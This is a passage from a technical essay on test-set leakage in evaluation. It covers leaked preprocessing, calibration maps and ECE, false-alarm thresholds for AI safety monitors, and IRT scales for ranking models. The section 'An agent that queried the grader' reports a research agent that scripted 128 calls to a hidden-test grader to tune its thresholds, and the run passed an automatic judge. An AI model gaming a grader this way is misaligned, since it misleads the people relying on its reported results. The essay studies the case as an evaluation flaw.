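Leaked column selection also uses the test labels, as did the voxel selection that Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised. When there are more columns per row, more of them match the test labels by chance, which fits the rise from 0.1 to 1.8 points in Roth's data.

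### Label-free steps that do bias the result

Label-free preprocessing is still not safe in general. Moscovich and Rosset analysed three common label-free steps mathematically and in simulations, and found that they can bias the error estimate in either direction.

Leaked preprocessing can make a model look worse than it is. This happens, for example, when a researcher keeps only the columns with the highest variance across the training and test rows combined, then fits a linear regression. The filter favours columns in which the test rows happen to have extreme values, and those values magnify any error in the columns' coefficients. In one simulation with 100 columns and 20 to 25 training rows, the regression was more accurate on new data than a rule that always predicts zero, but it had a higher test error, so a researcher who relied on the test error would have discarded the better model.

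In a simplified version that keeps one column, the bias grows in proportion to *p*/*n*, the number of columns divided by the number of training rows. The variance of the outcome also grows with *p*, so as columns are added, the bias relative to that variance approaches 1/*n*, or 5% with 20 rows.

Merging rare categories can make a model look better than it is. Suppose an analyst merges all categories that appear only once in the whole table, and the model predicts zero for the merged group. A category that appears once in the training rows and once in the test row is not merged, because the test row raises its count to two, so the model can use the training row to predict the test row exactly. If a new case comes from a category that appeared only once in the table, that category has already been merged and the model predicts zero. With 20 equally common categories, 20 training rows, one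 test row and no noise in the outcome, Moscovich and Rosset's formulas give an expected squared error of 0.36 on the test row and 0.72 on new data. In a simulation with a higher cut-off for rarity, changing either the noise level or the number of test rows could reverse the sign of the bias.

For most ordinary preprocessing steps, the bias disappears as rows are added, provided everything else stays fixed. Moscovich and Rosset prove that this is not true of every label-free step. Their counterexample is a contrived transformation that leaves the rows it was fitted on unchanged and replaces every other row with a constant. If the test rows were included in the fitting, a model can have zero error on them and still be useless on new rows, however large the table.

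These results are compatible with the near-zero averages for scaling. Roth's median table has about 100 rows per column, while the regression that looked worse than it was had four or five columns per row. The near-zero averages also combine positive and negative effects, so they don't rule out a larger effect in a particular analysis.

### Brain scans, and splits by hospital

Brain-imaging data are a harder test because they have many columns and few rows. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted young people's age, attention problems and reasoning-test scores from the strength of connections between brain regions. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table shows the results for one of their four data sets, which has 424 to 605 participants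 depending on the measure.

| Outcome | Clean correlation | Leaked selection of connections | Leaked covariate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning test | 0.30 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | +0.47 | −0.06 |

Covariate correction removes the part of the brain data that other recorded variables can account for. When the team fitted this correction to training and test participants together, performance fell by between 0 and 0.09 across the four data sets, so a leak can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

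Using the outcomes from the whole data set to select connections made a useless prediction of attention problems look moderately good. The leak inflated results more when the true signal was weaker. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Later work found that the article's model had no predictive power once the leaked selection was removed. The article had been cited 254 times and has since been retracted.

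Leaking the correction for differences between scanning sites had almost no effect on average, with changes between −0.01 and zero. Single runs on small samples varied much more. In one data set, the change ranged from −0.13 to +0.06 with 100 participants, so a researcher who runs a small study once can't rely on the average.

The effect of the leak also depends on how researchers split the data. With a random split, the training set usually includes people from the same sites as the test set, so fitting the correction on the test set as well adds little information. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) held out whole sites instead. They predicted autism diagnoses for 871 people from 17 sites, and compared a site correction that used the held-out site's scans, but not its diagnoses,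 with one that didn't use those scans.

Using those scans raised the AUC by 3.1 points for a random forest and 2.4 for a combination of models. A support vector machine gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant, and a graph neural network did not improve. These figures are upper bounds on the value of the extra scans, because the stricter procedure applied no correction to the held-out site. Whether the gain is illegitimate depends on what is claimed about the model. A hospital might get the same benefit if it could collect a batch of its own scans before using the model, but not if it had to diagnose its first patient.

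### A normalisation that marked the cancer types

The best-known recent dispute over leaked normalisation involved an apparent effect far larger than any average above. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that most major types of cancer have their own microbial signature in tissue and blood. Their classifiers told the types apart with accuracies mostly between 95 and 100%. They counted fragments of microbial DNA in thousands of samples and normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories.

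Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, compared the counts before and after normalisation. Before normalisation, one virus had a count of zero in all but one of 17,625 samples. Afterwards, 71 of the 79 samples of an adrenal gland cancer had exactly the same value for this virus, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use the normalised value to recognise the cancer, even though the virus was absent from those 71 samples.

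In their most telling test, they took only entries that had been zero before normalisation, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours. The raw data contained no information, so the classifiers should have failed. Instead, they detected a median of 94% of the tumours of the target type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Splitting the data into training and test samples did not prevent this, because normalisation had already added information about tumour type to both.

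Gihawi and colleagues could not identify exactly where the procedure had gone wrong. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), the original team replied that the normalisation never received the cancer types as input. They also trained classifiers on data from one sequencing centre at a time and found that raw and normalised counts predicted cancer type equally well.

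This reply doesn't explain how the zeros became informative. A correction may make them informative without using the labels if it uses a variable correlated with the labels. For example, if different centres had sequenced different cancers, a correction by centre could also have marked the cancer types. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn of the same danger when one site scans the patients and another scans the healthy controls. Neither side established that this happened here, but comparisons within a single centre would not detect it.

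Researchers also disputed the raw counts. Gihawi and colleagues found that most were at least ten times too high in the three cancers they checked, because the analysis had mistaken human DNA for microbial DNA. Sepich-Poore and colleagues attributed the difference largely to a newer human reference genome. A later re-analysis of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, also found inflated counts, often more than 1,000 times too high.

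Nature retracted the original article on 26 June 2024, after 610 citations (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024). Rob Knight, its senior researcher, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. At least a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of them after repeating their analysis with updated methods and failing to reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*).

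### From tables to AI benchmarks

Roth and Sharma both studied two-way classification of tabular data with small, classical models, and mostly split the data at random. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text and images, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise data. None of these experiments measured a leak in a language-model benchmark. Roth's study also needs independent replication, because Roth develops software designed to prevent such leaks and has not yet released the raw results, although the experiments did not use that software.

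The leak also works differently in these experiments, where a model trains on the leaked inputs and learns to exploit them. On most AI benchmarks, the leak affects only the scoring. The effect sizes in points therefore don't transfer directly, but the 1/*c* argument does: the fewer marked answers evaluators average into a reference, the more each one influences its own score.

The near-zero results depend on the measure used. Roth also leaked a probability calibrator and found that AUC changed by only 0.1 points. But AUC depends on the order of the cases, which a calibrator usually preserves, so it can't show whether the leak made the probabilities look more accurate than they were.

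## Calibration maps and thresholds fitted on the test answers

A language model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers is well calibrated if about 90% of those answers are right. Many models are overconfident or underconfident, so developers and evaluators often adjust the confidence with a *calibration map*, a function fitted to convert it into a probability that matches how often the answers are right. Fitting the map requires answers already marked right or wrong. If evaluators use the test answers, the reported calibration can improve even when the map makes the model's confidence on new questions less accurate.

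### Three common maps

*Temperature scaling* fits one number, the temperature T. It converts a confidence *p* into log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides z by T, and converts the result back into a probability. Dividing by a temperature of 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Temperatures above 1 move confidences towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it.

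*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and replaces z with az + b. Changing *b* raises or lowers all the confidences together. Temperature scaling can't do this, because a confidence of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) simulated classifiers whose scores reflected the wrong class frequencies, and temperature scaling failed to show how badly calibrated they were.

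*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that may take any shape as long as it never goes down. It works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence, and treat each outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) as its own step.
2. Wherever a step is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat until no step is higher than the next.

Five answers with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get the new confidences 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The number of steps can grow with the number of answers, which makes this map far more flexible than the other two.

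### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, ȳₖ is the share of them that are right, p̄ₖ is their average stated confidence, and *n* is the total number of answers. Researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, according to Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, but there is no agreed way to choose the number.

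Suppose a model answers 40 questions, stating a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% for each. It is perfectly calibrated, so in the long run those shares of its answers are right. On these 40 questions, by chance, slightly fewer are right than its stated confidences imply.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers expected | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.10 |
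| 95% | 20 | 19 | 18 | 0.05 |

The ECE is (10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.05)/40, or 0.075, although the true calibration error is zero. This is close to the average ECE of 0.072 that a perfectly calibrated model would get over repeated samples of 40 answers divided like this. The average is above zero because the formula adds up the sizes of the gaps, so a bin with more correct answers than expected can't offset one with fewer.

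More answers reduce this bias and more bins increase it. With 15 equally full bins and about 80% of the answers right in each, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 0.09 on 200 items, 0.04 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 10,000. The bias also depends on accuracy. On 1,000 items, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 if it got half of them right and 0.02 if it got 95% right, so comparing ECEs can favour the more accurate model even when both are equally well calibrated.

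### Fitting a map and judging it on the same answers

An evaluator who takes the 0.075 at face value may recalibrate the model on the same 40 answers. Isotonic regression replaces the three confidences with the observed shares, 50%, 70% and 90%. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of 1.42, gives 57%, 73% and 89%. The table shows the ECE before and after, assuming new answers fall into the three groups in the same proportions.

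| Confidence | ECE on the same 40 answers | Average ECE on 40 new answers | ECE on unlimited new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.056 |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0.100 | 0.075 |

The first column ranks the three options in the reverse of the correct order. Both maps were fitted to answers on which the model did badly by chance, so they make its confidence too low on new answers, and the effect is larger with isotonic regression. The middle column has the right order, but its values are so close together that a single test on 40 new answers would often rank the options wrongly.

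Isotonic regression gives an ECE of exactly zero on the data used for the fit, however the evaluator divides the range of confidence into bins. Each step of the fitted map equals the share of right answers on that step, and all the answers on a step get the same new confidence, so they land in the same bin. A map with no restrictions could go further. If no two answers had the same stated confidence, it could assign 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. Ferrer and Ramos point out that such a map appears to separate the classes perfectly, which it would certainly not do on another data set.

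A rigid map can also bring the ECE to zero. If the evaluator replaces every confidence with 75%, the model's overall accuracy on these 40 questions, the only occupied bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. But the new confidences can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is one reason Ferrer and Ramos want calibration measures kept out of comparisons between systems. They recommend proper scoring rules instead, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the true probabilities. Two examples are the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where *q* is the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

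Proper scoring rules don't prevent leakage, though. In the example, isotonic regression lowers the log loss on the same 40 answers from 0.511 to 0.489, but raises the expected log loss on new answers from 0.393 to 0.412. Fitting it to fewer answers could have raised the expected loss much more. The map fitted to the five answers above assigns 100% to two of them, and one wrong answer at 100% makes the log loss infinite.

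Maps with one or two fitted numbers are much safer on average than in this unlucky example. By the rule of two units of deviance per fitted number, temperature scaling on 200 items makes the average log loss look about 0.005 too low. That is small compared with most differences between models, though perhaps not compared with the difference between two well-calibrated ones.

### Measuring miscalibration and repairing it

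Overfitting a map to the test answers has opposite effects depending on how the evaluator uses the map. To improve the reported system, the evaluator replaces its confidences with the mapped ones, and overfitting makes the system look better than it is. To measure the system's miscalibration, the evaluator keeps the original confidences and reports how far they are from the map. Overfitting then makes the system look worse than it is, as it did with the 0.075.

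Ferrer and Ramos measure miscalibration by *calibration loss*, the amount by which a calibration map improves a proper score. They tested this measure on 400 simulated cases with known true probabilities, where a perfectly calibrated classifier should have shown no loss. When they fitted histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin, on the test data, the loss was positive even though the classifier was perfectly calibrated. When they fitted it by cross-validation instead, it made the probabilities worse, so the loss was negative. A multi-class relative of Platt scaling gave a loss close to zero both ways, since it had too few parameters to overfit much.

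A true calibration loss can't be negative for a good map, so the negative result shows that the map is unsuitable for this amount of data. An evaluator who fits the map on the test answers can't detect the problem this way.

ECE is like the first of these versions. Ferrer and Ramos note that it contains a histogram-binning map, which every study they found had fitted on the test data. They suggest treating the map like any other part of the system and fitting it on held-out data or by cross-validation.

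### ECE as a curve fitted to the test answers

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull make a similar point precisely. At first sight ECE involves no fitting, only averages within bins. They show that it is the result of a least-squares fit to the test answers, and they call this the *fit-on-the-test* view. The argument is short:

1. In each bin *k*, allow the curve to move all the stated confidences up or down by the same amount, so that c(p) = p + hₖ.
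2. Choose hₖ to minimise the squared difference between the curve and the outcomes. The best value is the average outcome minus the average confidence, ȳₖ − p̄ₖ.
3. Measure the average distance between the fitted curve and the stated confidences. Every answer in bin *k* contributes |hₖ|, so the average is Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|, which is the ECE.

An evaluator who reports expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins has fitted 15 numbers to the test answers. Using too many bins makes the calibration curve fit random noise, while using too few can hide real miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

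On this view, evaluators can choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit the shifts on part of the test answers, check how well the curve predicts the outcomes on the rest, and keep the number of bins that gives the best predictions. Kängsepp and colleagues prefer the smaller number when the difference in error is below 0.1%. This procedure stops evaluators from picking a number of bins that happens to make a model look good, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the final ECE still uses shifts fitted on all the test answers.

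Under the same view, evaluators can measure calibration with any other map, and Kängsepp and colleagues compared several. To have a true calibration curve to compare against, they estimated one from a million images in a collection of five million synthetic images. They then fitted each kind of map to a much smaller test set. The figures are average distances from the true curve, in percentage points, for classifiers that had already been recalibrated once.

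| Curve fitted to the test answers | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 15 equally full bins | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Equally full bins, number chosen by cross-validation | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Connected line segments, number chosen by cross-validation | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Platt scaling does better than isotonic regression on the small test set but worse on the large one, as expected, since its map is less flexible. Choosing the number of bins by cross-validation helps a little on both test sets, and using a continuous curve helps more.

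Kängsepp and colleagues tested how well each estimation method could rank six recalibration methods by their true calibration error, and none did well. The best at ranking, isotonic regression, had a rank correlation with the true order of 0.55 for the probability of a single class and 0.66 for the classifier's confidence in its own answer, where 1 would be perfect. Yet it was ninth of ten at estimating the size of the calibration error. A table that ranks recalibrated models by small differences in ECE on a few thousand items is therefore weak evidence about which is best calibrated.

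### What AUC cannot detect

In Roth's experiments, a leaked calibrator raised AUC by 0.001. Correct random-forest runs with different random seeds typically varied by more than that, with a median standard deviation of 0.0027, and Roth classes the leak as negligible. It is negligible for AUC, but the result hardly bears on calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which a strictly increasing map preserves.

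In the 40-answer example, the AUC is 0.73 for the stated, temperature-scaled and isotonic confidences. The ECE on the same answers falls from 0.075 to zero and the log loss also falls, so measuring only AUC would not have revealed the leakage.

Isotonic regression can be an exception because it can map different confidences to the same value. Suppose five answers, in order of increasing confidence, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The fitted map gives the second and third answers the same value, 0.5. AUC counts a tie as half a success, so it rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Temperature scaling can also change the order on multiple-choice questions if it acts on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose a model's probabilities are 50/50/0 on one question and 48/26/26 on another. Its top confidence is higher on the first question, but a temperature of 0.5 leaves that confidence at 50%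 and raises the top confidence on the second to 63%.

For a map with two parameters, fitted on a table of Roth's median size, the leak is probably harmless to log loss as well, because the expected optimism is 2/1,901, or about 0.001. That conclusion is based on the number of fitted parameters and doesn't extend to isotonic regression or to a benchmark with 200 items. Roth's data also show that a result on one measure may not hold on another. On 100 data sets, switching between six standard measures changed whether logistic regression or a random forest scored better in 31% of cases.

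### Thresholds for safety monitors

Some safety systems raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The score can come from a classifier that reads conversations, a monitor that watches an AI agent's actions, a *probe* (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations), or a statistic meant to expose deliberate underperformance. AUC has some protection because it depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a threshold can remove that protection, because moving the threshold changes which items count as detected.

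Evaluators can summarise a system that flags harmful items by its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmful items it flags when it flags 1% of harmless ones. They have to find the score threshold that gives 1%, and they often use the test set to find it. With 100 harmless transcripts, a 1% rate allows one false alarm, so they place the threshold just above the second-highest harmless score.

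On new transcripts, this threshold will on average produce false alarms at about twice the reported rate. When a new harmless transcript's score is ranked with the 100 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. It triggers an alarm if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/101, or 2.0%. With 50 harmless transcripts, even one false alarm would exceed 1%, so the evaluator must set the threshold above all 50 scores and report a rate of zero. The expected rate on new transcripts is then 1/51, again 2.0%.

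The table extends the calculation to larger test sets. Its detection rates are based on the assumption that harmless and harmful scores are both normally distributed, with the harmful mean two standard deviations higher. Under that assumption, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1% detects 37% of harmful transcripts.

| Harmless transcripts in the test set | False-alarm rate reported | Average rate on new transcripts | Range containing 90% of cases | Average detection rate reported |
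|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 2.0% | 0.1% to 5.8% | 41% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 0.4% to 4.7% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.7% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.2% | 37% |

The monitor does catch 44% of the harmful transcripts at the chosen threshold, but it is a mistake to label this the detection rate "at 1% false alarms". Adding more harmful transcripts would not fix this, because the threshold depends only on the harmless ones.

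The spread may matter more than the average bias when someone compares two monitors. With 100 harmless transcripts, this monitor's reported detection rate would fall between 25% and 63% in nine test sets out of ten, even with unlimited harmful transcripts. With 1,000, the range narrows to 31% to 45%. If two equally good monitors are tested on the same transcripts and rate the same harmless ones as suspicious, their reported detection rates shift partly together, but one or two awkward transcripts could still produce a ten-point lead.

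Fixing the threshold beforehand doesn't make it more accurate, since applying the same rule to 100 other harmless transcripts gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is also 2% on average. But the false-alarm rate measured on the test set is now right on average, and so is the detection rate that goes with it. The test set still has to be large enough. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on 100 harmless transcripts. An evaluator who sees no false alarms needs about 300 such transcripts to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

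If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the evaluator can also set the threshold without any transcripts. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a transcript is harmful. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > false-alarm cost/(false-alarm cost + miss cost).

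If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold depends on the monitor's calibration, so poor calibration makes the final result worse.

### Minimum and actual detection cost

Speaker recognition, which includes deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, has a good convention for reporting thresholds. Evaluations in that field, such as those organised by NIST, combine misses and false alarms into a *detection cost*:

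cost = (miss cost × share of targets × miss rate) + (false-alarm cost × share of non-targets × false-alarm rate).

They then report it twice. The *actual* cost uses the system's decisions at a threshold set before its developers saw the test answers. The *minimum* cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test answers. The minimum is an in-sample result, but readers can tell from the names which kind of threshold produced each number.

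The two monitors from the ten-transcript example show how to read the pair. If misses and false alarms each cost 1 and half of all transcripts are harmful, the cost is the share of decisions that are wrong.

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, threshold of 50 set on other transcripts | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimum cost, best threshold on these ten transcripts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 |

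The monitors separate these transcripts equally well at their best thresholds, but the new one does worse in practice because the threshold of 50 suits it less. A developer could conclude that the new monitor may need a different threshold, while the actual cost is the relevant figure for a buyer who has to use the monitors as supplied. The difference between the actual and minimum costs somewhat overstates how much a better threshold could help, because the minimum uses whichever threshold happened to work best on these transcripts.

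In 2006, Brümmer and du Preez extended the idea from one threshold to all thresholds. They compared a speaker-verification system's score with the score it would have had if its outputs had been adjusted by the best isotonic map, fitted on the test data. Ferrer and Ramos explain that this map is a natural counterpart to the minimum cost because, among maps that never reverse the order of two cases, it gives the lowest possible value of every proper scoring rule. They warn that the system would probably not reach such a low value on other data. Their calibration loss generalises the measure so that evaluators can fit the map on held-out data.

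### An agent that queried the grader

A threshold can leak even when the person or program choosing it never sees a test answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examines 800 runs in which AI agents did research tasks on their own. In one run, an agent based on the language model GLM-5.2 had to classify records from three network traffic data sets as attacks or normal activity.

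The agent trained ordinary classifiers on the training data, which was legitimate. It then wrote a script that submitted predictions for each candidate threshold to the grading service, read back the accuracy on the hidden test set, and kept the threshold with the highest accuracy. According to the log, it called the grader 128 times. The final thresholds were 0.99992, 0.9955 and 0.9138, which Fei and colleagues describe as extreme values that the agent did not choose on held-out data.

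The automatic judge still marked the run as valid. It had rejected other runs for more obvious shortcuts, including one in which the agent copied the exact solution of an equation from the task's instructions and trained nothing. The threshold run had a real model with real predictions, and the source of its last three numbers was visible only in the log of calls.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the agent's margin over the best published result was "largely manufactured by calibration to the evaluator". This is plausible but hard to verify, since they report no accuracy for thresholds chosen on other data. Luck alone may not explain a large margin. On a hidden set of 10,000 records with an accuracy of 95%, the best of 128 equally good and independent tries would gain about 0.6 points by chance. Neighbouring thresholds would gain less, because they classify almost all records alike and so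 are far from independent. The agent may have gained more by learning something true about the test set, such as how many of its records were attacks. That would also explain the extreme thresholds, and it would still be an unfair advantage over systems whose developers had to choose thresholds without feedback from the grader.

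## Difficulty scales fitted on the models and items being compared

A difficulty scale changes how much each item counts, whereas a threshold or calibration map adjusts the outputs of a single system. Evaluators usually estimate the scale from the answers of many models, including the ones they want to compare. The standard tool is *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that places item difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale. IRT lets evaluators compare models that answered different items and find the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. It requires estimating at least one number for every item, often from the answers of a few dozen models.

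### The two-parameter model

In the version that most of the studies below use, the probability that model *m* answers item *j* correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))),

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its *discrimination*. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2, so discrimination measures how sharply an item separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it.

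Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so the fit estimates all of them from one table of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, alternate between models and items:

1. Start from rough guesses for every number.
2. Hold the item numbers fixed and move each model's ability to the value that makes its answers most likely.
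3. Hold the abilities fixed and do the same for each item's difficulty and discrimination.
4. Rescale everything to a fixed origin and unit, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

They warn that the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one overall.

The rescaling is necessary because the data can't determine the origin or the unit. The probabilities stay the same if 1 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the discriminations are halved. Analysts often take the origin and unit from the pool of models. For example, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) pulls the abilities towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As with z-scores, the gap between two models then shrinks if several much stronger ones join the pool.

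Difficulty alone can't reverse the order of two models that answered the same items. If all items discriminate equally, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. Otherwise, each right answer is weighted by the item's discrimination, so a model with fewer right answers can rank higher.

Takayama and Shimizu saw the effect of these weights in high-school government questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Models with similar average scores received different ability estimates and formed separate bands on a graph. One band consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the bands almost merged. They point out that this near-merging follows from how the fit works and is not evidence that the model families perform alike.

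### Two models and a free difficulty for every item

The problem with fitting models and items together is clearest with only two models. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same items, all items discriminate equally, and the new model's ability is higher by an unknown amount δ. The new model alone is right on 120 items and the old model alone on 80. Items that both models got right or both got wrong don't help estimate δ, because the fit matches these results perfectly by making the items infinitely easy or infinitely hard.

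A joint maximum-likelihood fit chooses the gap and all the difficulties to make the observed answers as likely as possible:

1. For each of the 200 informative items, the most likely difficulty is exactly midway between the two abilities.
2. At that difficulty, the new model is right with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−δ/2)), and the old model is wrong with the same probability.
3. Each of the 120 items therefore has a likelihood of q², and each of the 80 has a likelihood of (1 − q)². The product is largest at q = 120/200 = 0.6.
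4. This gives δ/2 = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so δ = 0.81.

*Conditional* estimation avoids estimating the difficulties. If exactly one model gets an item right, the odds that it is the new one are exp(δ), because the item's difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Setting exp(δ) = 120/80 gives δ = ln(1.5) = 0.41, half the joint estimate. If the old model has a 50% chance of solving an item, the new model's chance is 60% by the conditional estimate and 69% by the joint estimate.

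Adding items doesn't correct the joint estimate. With 1,200 and 800 informative items it is still 0.81, because each new item adds a difficulty to estimate from only two answers. The joint fit also overstates the evidence for a difference between the models. Its likelihood-ratio statistic is exactly twice the conditional one, so a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 17% of the time when the two models are equally good.

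With M models, the joint fit stretches the gaps between their estimated abilities by a factor of roughly M/(M − 1). When the abilities are close together, the fit estimates each model's distance from the average by dividing its surplus of right answers by the chance variation in the items. For an item that a share *p* of the models get right, this variation is p(1 − p). The fit takes *p* from the same M answers, and scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The estimated variation is therefore only (M − 1)/M of its true value on average, which makes the distances too large.

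Fitting stretches the scale by 25% with five models, 6% with 18 and 0.5% with 192. Estimating a separate discrimination parameter for each item uses more of the data and probably stretches the scale further.

Each fit stretches all the gaps between models by the same factor, so the ranking does not change, but comparisons between fits may be misleading. Suppose evaluators fit a scale to five models and repeat the fit when the pool has grown to 50. The stretch factor falls from 1.25 to 1.02, so the top model's lead over another of the original five appears to shrink by 18%.

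*Marginal* estimation can also avoid the stretch. It treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution and averages over their possible values instead of picking the best value for each item. In the two-model example, the odds are exp(δ) at every difficulty, so averaging leaves them unchanged and the estimate is near 0.41.

To remove most of the stretch, the method must average over the item difficulties. The usual marginal method in educational testing averages over the test-takers' abilities instead, because an exam has many people and few questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this usual method to language models. Each item keeps its own free difficulty, so with a handful of models and thousands of items, most of the stretch would remain. This hardly matters in their study, which has up to 192 models.

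### Choosing the most discriminating items

Evaluators often use an IRT fit to choose a short test from the items with the highest discrimination. In the two-model example, these are the 120 items that only the new model got right, so on a 25-item test drawn from them, the new model would score 25 and the other model 0.

Luck can produce the same result in larger pools. Suppose ten models answer 5,000 items unrelated to ability, and a random five get each item right. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so on about 20 items the five right answers will come from the five best models. The fit to such an item keeps improving as its curve gets steeper, so its estimated discrimination has no upper limit. Sorting the items by discrimination will put these items at the top.

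This kind of selection favours the strongest models in the pool, because many of the chosen items are ones they happened to get right and weaker models happened to get wrong. For a model outside the pool, the main problem is that the short test is less precise than the fit implies.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of the apparent discrimination is real. Their eight safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The researchers split the models into two halves at random, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. They then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other half, averaging over ten splits.

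| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination kept, ordinary fit | 28% | 38% |
| Discrimination kept, fit with priors | 68% | 76% |
| Implied information kept, ordinary fit | 8% | 14% |
| Implied information kept, fit with priors | 46% | 58% |

The priors are assumptions that extreme item values are unlikely, and they pull the estimates towards typical values. The last two rows are rough calculations. The information an item gives about a model whose ability is near the item's difficulty grows with the square of the item's discrimination, so an item that loses almost three quarters of its discrimination loses more than nine tenths of that information. Even with priors, a 25-item AdvBench test would be less than half as informative as its own fit suggests.

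Adding models to the pool reduces the error in the item estimates, but slowly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Repeated runs of the same model can't replace a larger pool, because they reduce the noise in that model's answers without adding another test-taker.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their short benchmarks over 20 random splits of the models. In each split, they chose the items using three quarters of the models and measured the root mean squared error on the remaining quarter. They built a 25-item test for each of three abilities and compared it with random sets of 25 items. The rank correlation shows how well each test reproduces the models' order on the full benchmarks.

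| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm that depends on context | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items outperform random ones on models that weren't used to choose them, though only slightly for the third ability. The advantage fades as tests get longer. When the team chose each model's next item based on its earlier answers, ten items gave 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones on three of the benchmarks. By 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

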